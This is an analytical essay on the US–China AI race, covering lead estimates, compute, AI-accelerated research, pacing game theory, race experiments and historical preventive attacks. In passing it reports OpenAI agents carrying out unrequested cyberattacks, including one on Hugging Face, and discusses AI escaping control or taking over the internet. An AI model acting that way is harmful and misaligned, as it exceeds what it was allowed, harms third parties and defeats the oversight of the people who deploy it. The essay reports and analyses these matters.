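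The difference between AISI's two types of test suggests that short tests can also be a poor guide to how a model performs in real work. Estimates of the gap also depend on the period measured. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek R1. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that DeepSeek's earlier V3 model had matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on benchmarks in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. Nathan Lambert gave a wider range in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, writing that open models had always been six to 18 months behind.

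Comparing open models with closed ones is only a rough way to compare China with the United States. It works because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, but it depends on what companies choose to publish as well as on what they can build. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Kimi, but this does not show that the United States trails China.

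Companies on both sides also keep some of their models' capabilities from the public. Raschka pointed out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, so a comparison of generally available models would have missed it. By September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a Chinese model had similarly strong cyber abilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi's ability to write working exploits before publishing the model. Public scores can therefore understate either side's capabilities, and outsiders can't tell which side's they understate more.

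Converting scores into months adds a further distortion because progress comes in bursts. Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponded to 8 points on its index. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in models, but its size also depends on what is counted. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which agrees with Wang's ratio of seven to one. Sullivan said that China makes only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. If that means 40 percent of what American companies have, the ratio is only two and a half to one. The Epoch figures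 count chips in the country where they arrive, while Sullivan's also includes machines abroad that Chinese companies can use.

Chips matter even when the models are close, as Moonshot found in July 2026. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Wang thought the gap in computing power was still widening and that Chinese chips would need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones.

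### When a steady lead in months hides a growing gap

If AI starts to speed up AI research, a lead of a given number of months will matter more, because progress will be faster. The leader would probably benefit first.

Suppose both sides improve by one unit of capability a month, and the trailing side is six months, or six units, behind. The leader's AI then becomes good enough at research to double the leader's speed. The table shows the position a year later, depending on when the trailing side's speed doubles too.

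| When the trailing side's speed doubles | Gap in capability after a year | Lead in months after a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader's | 6 units | 3 |
| Six months after the leader's | 12 units | 6 |
| Not within the year | 18 units | 9 |

If the leading side doubles its speed of progress and the trailing side does the same six months later, the lead is still six months but the gap in capability has doubled. Each further doubling of speed that reached the trailing side six months late would double the gap again without changing the lead.

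The best public evidence on whether such a speed-up has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic employees and examining internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

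At 1.9 times the old pace, a six-month lead equals about 11 months of earlier progress. But METR's estimate was only 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and estimates from other analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

These figures cast some doubt on the idea that China is catching up. On Raschka's measure, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release in November 2026. If the pace of American progress doubled between those releases, 64 days now is worth about as much as 128 days then, and the gap in capability has hardly changed. If the pace is only 1.4 times as fast, the gap has shrunk by about 30 percent. In both cases, Chinese developers must also have sped up considerably, or they would have fallen further behind.

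AI R&D may keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had observed no bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human researchers, less than a year away.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This secrecy helps protect the lead, but it also makes it harder for the Chinese government to know how large the lead is.

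Anthropic's public statements were a little more reassuring than its private ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said AI was not yet speeding up the company's research by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. The differences are small, but a foreign analyst who learns of them may start to assume that American labs are always further ahead than they admit.

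### The cryptography announcement

On 2 December 2026, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

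After the announcement, anyone estimating the American lead had to allow for unreleased models that could find flaws in cryptography already in use. The announcement did not change any benchmark scores. Kimi was 93 days behind the best public models on 3 December, a figure Raschka worked out because the news had raised the question of how far behind open-weight models were.

A government is likely to care more about codebreaking than about most benchmarks, because codebreaking could expose military and diplomatic messages. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Chinese officials therefore have to consider that American intelligence agencies may have known about these weaknesses for some time and may know of others. There is no public evidence that anyone has exploited them. The companies had good reason to withhold the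 details, since publishing them would help attackers, but without them China cannot judge how far its own labs are from making the same discoveries.

The official wording added to the uncertainty. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice on the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The agencies also called the developers "SI companies", meaning super intelligence. A reader in Beijing could take the term as a fashionable label or as an American judgement about what the companies are close to building.

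The advantage may not last. China can switch to encryption without these weaknesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI noted that labs outside the US are also doing research. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that the ability comes with general progress in AI, so Chinese models may acquire it too. By Fearon's reasoning, a temporary loss of power would give China less reason to attack. But its leaders would have to believe that the loss was temporary, and the announcement gave them little evidence of that.

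### What Americans and Chinese believe

American opinions on the size of the lead vary, even among people looking at the same models. At the Harvard event where Sullivan described a material lead of about six months, Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

New releases can quickly change the perceived lead. After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought the gap with the United States could narrow to weeks. Willison reported in October that K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on another widely used index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By early December, after new American releases, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to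 12 points on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

The evidence about Chinese beliefs is less direct. Moonshot's own benchmarks showed K3.1 Pro roughly level with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but Moonshot has a commercial reason to present its model that way. Wang wrote that some Chinese researchers think combining AI with robotics is a better route to general intelligence than the American focus on better models. They may not consider a six-month gap in language models very important.

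Beijing's chip policy is more informative. Wang noted that both governments restrict Chinese labs' use of Nvidia chips, and that Beijing does so because it wants the labs to buy domestic ones. If Chinese leaders expected a lag of a few months in AI to end their country's independence, they would probably let its labs use the best chips they could get. Beijing seems to worry more about depending on American suppliers, which suggests that it expects a long competition. But the policy might also reflect a fear that Washington would cut off the supply at a critical moment, so it doesn't prove that Chinese leaders are relaxed about the gap.

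Public reactions don't settle the matter. When China's foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering" in September, it may have doubted that the danger was near, or it may have suspected that the American companies wanted to hold China back. The day after the cryptography statement, the Chinese business outlet Yicai published a short, neutral news item, *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明* (Lü, 2026), which repeated the companies' assurances and did not discuss what the discoveries meant for the balance between the two countries. Alarmed officials would have had good reason to keep quiet.

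Neither government acts as though the present lead were decisive. Trump says "whoever wins AI wins," but he opposes slowing down because he wants to stay ahead, which implies that China could still catch up. Sullivan thinks China is not yet ready for an agreement on pacing, but he still expects the two countries to need diplomacy. Beijing keeps its labs from buying better chips, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought the next few months would settle the contest. Both governments could come to see a lead of the same length as decisive if automated research made each month of lead matter much more.

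## Whether leaders use a lead to slow down, and whether trailing sides take more risks

A lead of three to nine months makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it by slowing down. Armstrong and colleagues assumed the leader would do so, because the leader in their model gains nothing from winning by a wide margin. But real companies usually earn more the further ahead they are. A trailing side could also cancel the benefit by taking more risks to catch up. The evidence so far comes from game theory, a few months of public debate and two experiments.

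### When a leader pauses

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can change the speed of their AI development at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research and better institutions raise a safety threshold, the level of capability that people can handle safely. The threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1.

A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any moment, and the risk grows with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold reduces the risk only as the threshold catches up, because the existing AI is still too capable for the available safety methods.

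A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *a*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *b*. Racing speed is 1, and safety research moves at speed *g*. If both firms race instead of moving at the speed of safety research, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). If its rival races, a firm that slows down gives up more profit growth, (1 − *g*)*a*, because its own progress slows while its rival's continues at full speed.

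Fudenberg and Koh compared these two amounts with the "effective hazard", the constant risk of disaster that would harm a firm racing from the threshold as much as the actual, rising risk does. They looked for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The example in the table uses *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
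| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting pacing at the threshold is not |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

They then set the effective hazard at 0.9 and considered a leader that is exactly at the safety threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, the rival keeps racing until it draws level. The leader's payoff depends on what the rival does next. The figures below are the leader's expected future profits, relative to its rate of profit at the start.

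| What the leader does | What the rival does | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down and keeps pacing | Races until level, then paces too | 0.370 |
| Races from the start | Races throughout | 0.345 |
| Slows down until the rival is level, then races | Races throughout | 0.340 |

Slowing down is the leader's best choice if it expects the rival to slow down too, and a mistake otherwise. Both firms would be better off if they both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone.

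A wider lead makes this leader less willing to slow down, because the rival takes longer to catch up and the leader loses profits until the two begin to pace together. With the same numbers, a leader at the threshold slows down if its lead is less than about 0.29 and races forever if it is wider. The effective hazard must be above the upper cutoff for a leader at the threshold to hold back at some point however large its lead. This is a serious problem for the argument that a wide lead makes the leader careful, at least if the leader values the lead for its own sake.

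A leader that is far above the safety threshold may never pause, even though the danger is greater. In the example, a leader that is 0.1 ahead pauses only if it is less than about 0.38 above the threshold. Beyond that, waiting for safety research to catch up would take so long that the leader would lose a great deal of growth and might suffer a disaster anyway. If the model is right, companies are most likely to agree to slow down before their systems become very dangerous.

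Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that keeps to the speed of safety research gives up little. Greater patience also helps. So does a higher risk of disaster, because a leader that slows down reduces the danger, at least until its rival overtakes it. In Tan's model, by contrast, a worse disaster does not slow the race, because a state that waits only lets its rival deploy an equally dangerous system.

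Fudenberg and Koh thought the results might also apply to the United States and China. Countries may mind a rival's progress more than companies do, which would bring *b* closer to *a*. If *b* were 1.9 instead of 1, the cutoffs in the example would be 0.05 and 1. Pacing would be possible at almost any level of risk, since the two sides would gain very little by racing together. But a side that expected its rival to race would be as reluctant to slow down as it was when *b* was 1.

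The model leaves out much of what makes a race between states dangerous. In it, a firm can lose only its profits and cannot attack its rival. The trailing firm also does no harm by racing, because only the more capable AI creates risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a trailing side can cause a disaster by deploying something it does not understand. Pacing depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing, so it is harder to sustain when firms hide their newest models.

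### The call to pace the frontier

In January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing down was impossible, because autocracies would carry on even if democracies slowed down. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, described Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called for slowing AI development, as a change of direction. Amodei gave two reasons for the change. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

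Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outside evaluators confirm that they had. He did not want to halt the training of new models. In the first step of his plan, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The joint slowdown by democratic countries and the approach to authoritarian ones would follow. He expected the joint slowdown to need government help, because the law makes some kinds of coordination between companies difficult, and he accepted that it would be hard to check whether authoritarian governments complied.

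The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support. Some of their staff were among the 1,386 employees of leading AI companies who had already signed a statement in July urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei as arguing that democratic countries can slow down without China only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Most current estimates of that lead would allow a delay of three to nine months. Amodei wanted an extra year or two for alignment work, so the rest of the time would have to come from Chinese restraint or a larger American lead.

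Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called on the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He thought that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, but he proposed a law with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Amodei wants China to slow down while export controls keep it behind, but these two requests may conflict. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the trailing firm slows down only after it has caught up. Getting China to slow down while it is still behind is a harder bargain to strike. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. In their view, the United States needs a threat, which they called throttling, to bring China to a mutual deal.

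The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, was more hopeful about talks. It urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to share worries about losing control of AI and to start discussing how to moderate the pace of its development. The governments did not agree to a slower pace.

Critics attacked the proposal from opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought it would help China and sided with Trump's view of the race. Bauschard agreed that the United States could not stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had not shown that a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. A small advantage on an AI benchmark does not by itself produce drones, factories or trained soldiers. Bauschard also saw a contradiction in warning that AI might escape human control and then assuming that it would obey whichever government owned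 it.

That last objection is only partly fair. Amodei warned in his essay that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI and that, if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily. His warning covered both obedient and disobedient AI. But the objection weakens the case for staying ahead regardless of the consequences, because an American AI that nobody controlled would not protect the United States.

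### What a lead in computing power could pay for

The United States would not need China's consent to slow down if it could do so without letting China catch up. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argued that it could, because its most important lead is the several years it is ahead in computing power, rather than the few months it is ahead in research. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this possibility because both firms have the same top speed, and a leader that slows down always loses some of its lead to a rival that races.

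Parrack's estimates for a leading American lab with about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. If the Chinese lab put all its computing power into research and the American lab used twice that amount, the American lab would work about 1.4 times as fast and gain nearly five months of progress on its rival each year. It would still have more than 40 percent of its computing power left for safety, security and customers.

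Parrack's version of pacing limits research but not deployment, so the United States could keep deploying more AI in its economy and armed forces. If China used half its computing power for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment as China. It could then use several AI systems to defend against each Chinese attacker.

These results depend on the size of the computing advantage, so the table repeats the calculation with the smaller ratios implied by figures from Epoch AI and Jake Sullivan. The last column covers an objection Parrack considered, that China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. It assumes, for illustration, that the largest American developer controls a quarter of American computing power.

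| US computing power compared with China's | US advantage in deployment after matching Chinese research | Largest US developer compared with all of China |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 17 times | 2.25 times |
| 7 times | 13 times | 1.75 times |
| 2.5 times | 4 times | 0.63 times |

If the United States had seven or nine times China's computing power, a single American company could slow down a good deal even if China pooled all of its own. If the ratio were two and a half to one, that company would have less computing power than a united Chinese project, so the American companies would have to cooperate. The United States would keep an advantage in deployment in every case, although a much smaller one.

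Parrack also thought American labs were not on course to protect their secrets from a foreign government and saw this as another reason to slow down, since doing so would give them time to improve their security. The argument is strongest if security work needs time more than money. If a lab slowed its research without improving its security, China could still steal its results.

The United States could probably slow down somewhat without losing its lead, but it is more doubtful that its companies and government will choose to. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic wrote that America's main task was to avoid squandering its advantage. Parrack treats at least part of that advantage as room to slow down.

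### What the companies did

Anthropic committed to the first of Amodei's steps without waiting for its rivals. By November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, who can report that a company is going too fast but cannot make it slow down. Puel noted that no lab had promised such unilateral measures before, but called them modest.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, made a similar objection. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argued that bank supervision works because governments can punish banks.

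On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed the four layers of control that it asks for:

- Companies monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and use.
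- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although it acknowledges that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Its shared standards and regular meetings could still make a future slowdown easier, but the accord doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

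The clearest delays that autumn were OpenAI's forced pauses and cancelled release, which followed accidents. According to Parrack, OpenAI also notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved. This shows that a leading company will stop when its own systems cause trouble in public. Using a lead to prevent such trouble is a different decision, because the drawbacks come before any visible benefit.

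Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, for its mission. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was sceptical, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had not delayed the sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported many of Amodei's proposals but argued that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence encourages others to race. Amodei replied that a company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices from first place, but conceded that it has some from second.

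METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which gives no sign of a slowdown. But the estimate covers much more than the weeks after Amodei's essay, so it cannot show whether the company slowed down in September. Two or three months is also too short to pass a law or negotiate a treaty.

The companies' behaviour fits the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm would rather go slower but keeps racing because it expects the others to race. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a company risks little by calling for a joint slowdown while nobody can impose one. Their behaviour under an enforceable limit would be better evidence. So far, no leading developer is known to have deliberately given up a large part of its lead for safety, except when accidents forced it to.

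### Human players who fall behind

Evidence on trailing sides is even harder to find, because researchers can't assign governments to lead or trail. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han instead had pairs of paid volunteers play rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps.

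Unsafe development also earned players more in every round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared the prize.

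The winner could then lose everything in a setback. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Players who finished behind faced no risk of a setback.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only about 7 if it was 90 percent. Even at the 90 percent maximum, a player had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once. In a nine-round race where every other choice was Safe, that player would take a 10 percent risk to win the whole prize instead of sharing it, which would raise their expected payoff from 59 to about 99 units.

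The final analysis included 338 people from 172 pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people choose Safe more often, but they found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Scores on a separate test of willingness to gamble did not predict people's choices either.

In a further analysis of 2,888 decisions, the rival's last move was the strongest influence on a player's choice. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

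A player's position had a smaller effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 43 percent of the time when one step ahead and 57 percent when one step behind. A one-step gap opens after two rounds in which one player chooses Unsafe and the other chooses Safe.

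This result is fragile. It was barely significant in the full analysis and not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. It also depended on the previous round. When the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. The researchers found the pattern after their planned tests had failed, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it.

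The experiment's rules may explain why players who were behind took more risks. A player who expected to lose had little reason to worry about a setback that only winners could suffer, so choosing Unsafe was sensible. A state that caused an AI disaster would be hurt whether or not it was ahead, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a trailing government would weigh that risk.

### Language models in the same race

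Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the same game with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). In the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The seven models' rates ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent of the time.

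Players with similar averages could have different reasons for their choices. GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54 percent was close to the human average, but its rival's last move was a poor predictor of its next choice. That move was the best predictor for humans and Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the players.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. In some races, they described the company's executive as cautious or willing to gamble. The table shows how often players in each position chose Unsafe.

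| Model and description | First or tied for first | In between | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, executive very willing to gamble | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-nano took more risks when behind if it had no description to follow, but more when ahead if it played a gambler. Pham and colleagues suspected that the gambler result occurred because Unsafe choices move a player into the lead, so the leaders in those races were mostly players who had already been taking risks. Similarly, human winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, but this doesn't show that winning made them careless, because choosing Unsafe may have helped them win.

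The description of the executive affected choices far more than position in the race did. Across the models tested this way, changing the description from the most cautious executive to the one most willing to gamble raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. The main comprehension test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. These results are weak evidence about how people would behave, and even weaker evidence about how governments would.

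Despite its limits, the human experiment is more useful for what it suggests about imitation. Players responded more strongly and consistently to their rival's last choice than to who was ahead. If governments behaved similarly, a leader's restraint could make the trailing side more careful even if the gap stayed the same. But the players saw each other's choices after every round, while a government may not learn for months whether a rival's developers have slowed down.

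## Whether a trailing state would attack

The players in the race experiment could take risks to catch up, but unlike governments, they could not attack each other. Fearon's inequality shows when a state that is losing ground could gain by attacking, but it takes the costs and the chance of success as given. Historical evidence is needed to see how governments judge those costs and chances in practice.

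Burdette and Demelash (2025), in the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether states would go to war if AGI transformed the balance of power, either to keep that advantage for themselves or to deny it to a rival. After analysing three scenarios, they concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They also thought that states were more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

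Most of the debate about wide leads concerns whether the trailing side would attack while it still can. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the leader might also attack, to preserve its monopoly by stopping its rival from catching up. A wide lead could then cause a war even if the trailing side were willing to accept being behind.

A retitled version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the same finding to preventive attacks instead of preventive wars. A preventive attack does not always lead to war between the two states, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

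### Why the leader might be the attacker

A state that has AGI has seen what it can do, while a trailing state has to guess. The leader could also use its AGI to find targets and break into networks, and its rival would have no AGI for defense. But the leader usually has less at stake, because it would probably keep its independence if its monopoly ended.

A simple calculation shows how these differences could balance out. Suppose a major war would be as bad for either government as domination by its rival, and count each as a loss of 1. The trailing side thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the leader will dominate it, and a 30 percent chance that an attack would prevent this. Attacking would then reduce its expected loss from domination by 0.15 (0.5 × 0.3), so an attack is worthwhile only if the chance that it causes a major war is below 15 percent.

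The leader might be 90 percent sure that its rival will soon build AGI too, and think an attack has a 60 percent chance of preventing this. If losing its monopoly would count as a loss of 0.5, attacking reduces the leader's expected loss by 0.27, so it would accept up to a 27 percent chance of war. If losing the monopoly would count as a loss of 0.25, the limit falls to 13.5 percent, slightly below the trailing side's. Which side is more likely to attack therefore depends a good deal on how much the leader values its monopoly.

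CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. If the trailing state attacked to prevent a monopoly, it would do so in the second phase or early in the third. If the leader attacked to preserve its monopoly, it would do so later in the third. But CNAS warns that the phases might blur together if nobody can tell exactly when AGI arrives. The leader would then be less sure what it had, which would weaken one of its reasons for attacking.

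CNAS also doubts that AGI would bring dominance automatically. A state would have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons and influence, and some of those efforts might fail. That gives a trailing state time to respond without force. The leader might also be tempted to protect its monopoly for longer, since benefiting from it would take years.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The closest historical parallel to a monopoly on AGI is the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons. American officials expected the end of that monopoly to leave the country much worse off, because the Soviet Union would eventually be able to destroy American cities. Some people wanted to act before that happened. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to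 make atomic weapons before that country became a threat.

American intelligence knew the Soviet atomic bomb programme existed but knew little about its sites or progress. In mid-1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, and the United States found out from radioactive debris that an aircraft collected over the Pacific.

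Even with better intelligence, the United States might have held back, because its monopoly did not give it a decisive advantage. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. The Harmon report, a military study from May 1949, estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself bring about a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. Many officials also found starting such a war repugnant, and NSC-68, the government's main strategy paper of 1950, rejected the idea.

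The trailing side did not attack either. The Soviet Union had no good way of striking the American homeland, and its army in Europe gave it some protection. It could also steal the technology instead. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on so much information that the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design.

This case supports the finding that war is unlikely even when a government expects a large shift in power, but the reasons for American restraint might not apply to a leading state with AGI. The United States held back partly because its arsenal was small and it mistakenly believed its monopoly would last several more years. A state with AGI might have better intelligence and might be able to expand its forces much faster.

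### China's first bomb

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both faced the prospect of a nuclear-armed China. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act to stop China's programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest.

American officials disagreed about how much a Chinese bomb would matter. A State Department planning study completed in 1964 concluded that a small arsenal would do little to change the real balance of power. It also warned that an attack might delay the programme by only a few years, and that planners could not be sure they had found all the important facilities.

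That second doubt was justified. Officials knew from satellite photographs of the test site that a test was coming. But analysts expected a plutonium bomb, and China's used enriched uranium, so they had misjudged which plants mattered most. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. They left open striking the facilities if a war with China began for another reason. China held its first test a month later.

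The Soviet Union came closer to attacking in 1969, after its troops had fought Chinese forces on their border. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and had a small number of nuclear weapons, so a strike that missed some could have led to nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union would also have risked a long war with a country of about 800 million people. Soviet leaders opened talks instead, and it is unclear how seriously they had considered attacking.

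A visible programme was not enough to trigger an attack in either case. The Americans thought the shift in power was too small to justify an attack, and the Soviet Union waited until China had some ability to hit back.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli bombers destroyed the Osirak reactor, which France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed an Iraqi nuclear weapon would threaten Israel's existence, so he expected to lose much more from it than American officials had expected to lose from China's bomb.

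The reactor was also a far easier target than any in the other two cases. It was a single above-ground complex where French engineers worked and which international inspectors visited. Begin thought he had only months left to act, because bombing the reactor after it started running could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no border with Israel, and it was already at war with Iran. Even so, the heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services had doubts about the raid.

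Israel had tried lesser measures first. Saboteurs, almost certainly Israeli agents, blew up reactor parts in a French warehouse in 1979, but this delayed the reactor only modestly. The sequence resembles the escalation ladder in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and suggests that sabotage can be a step towards a strike as well as a substitute for one.

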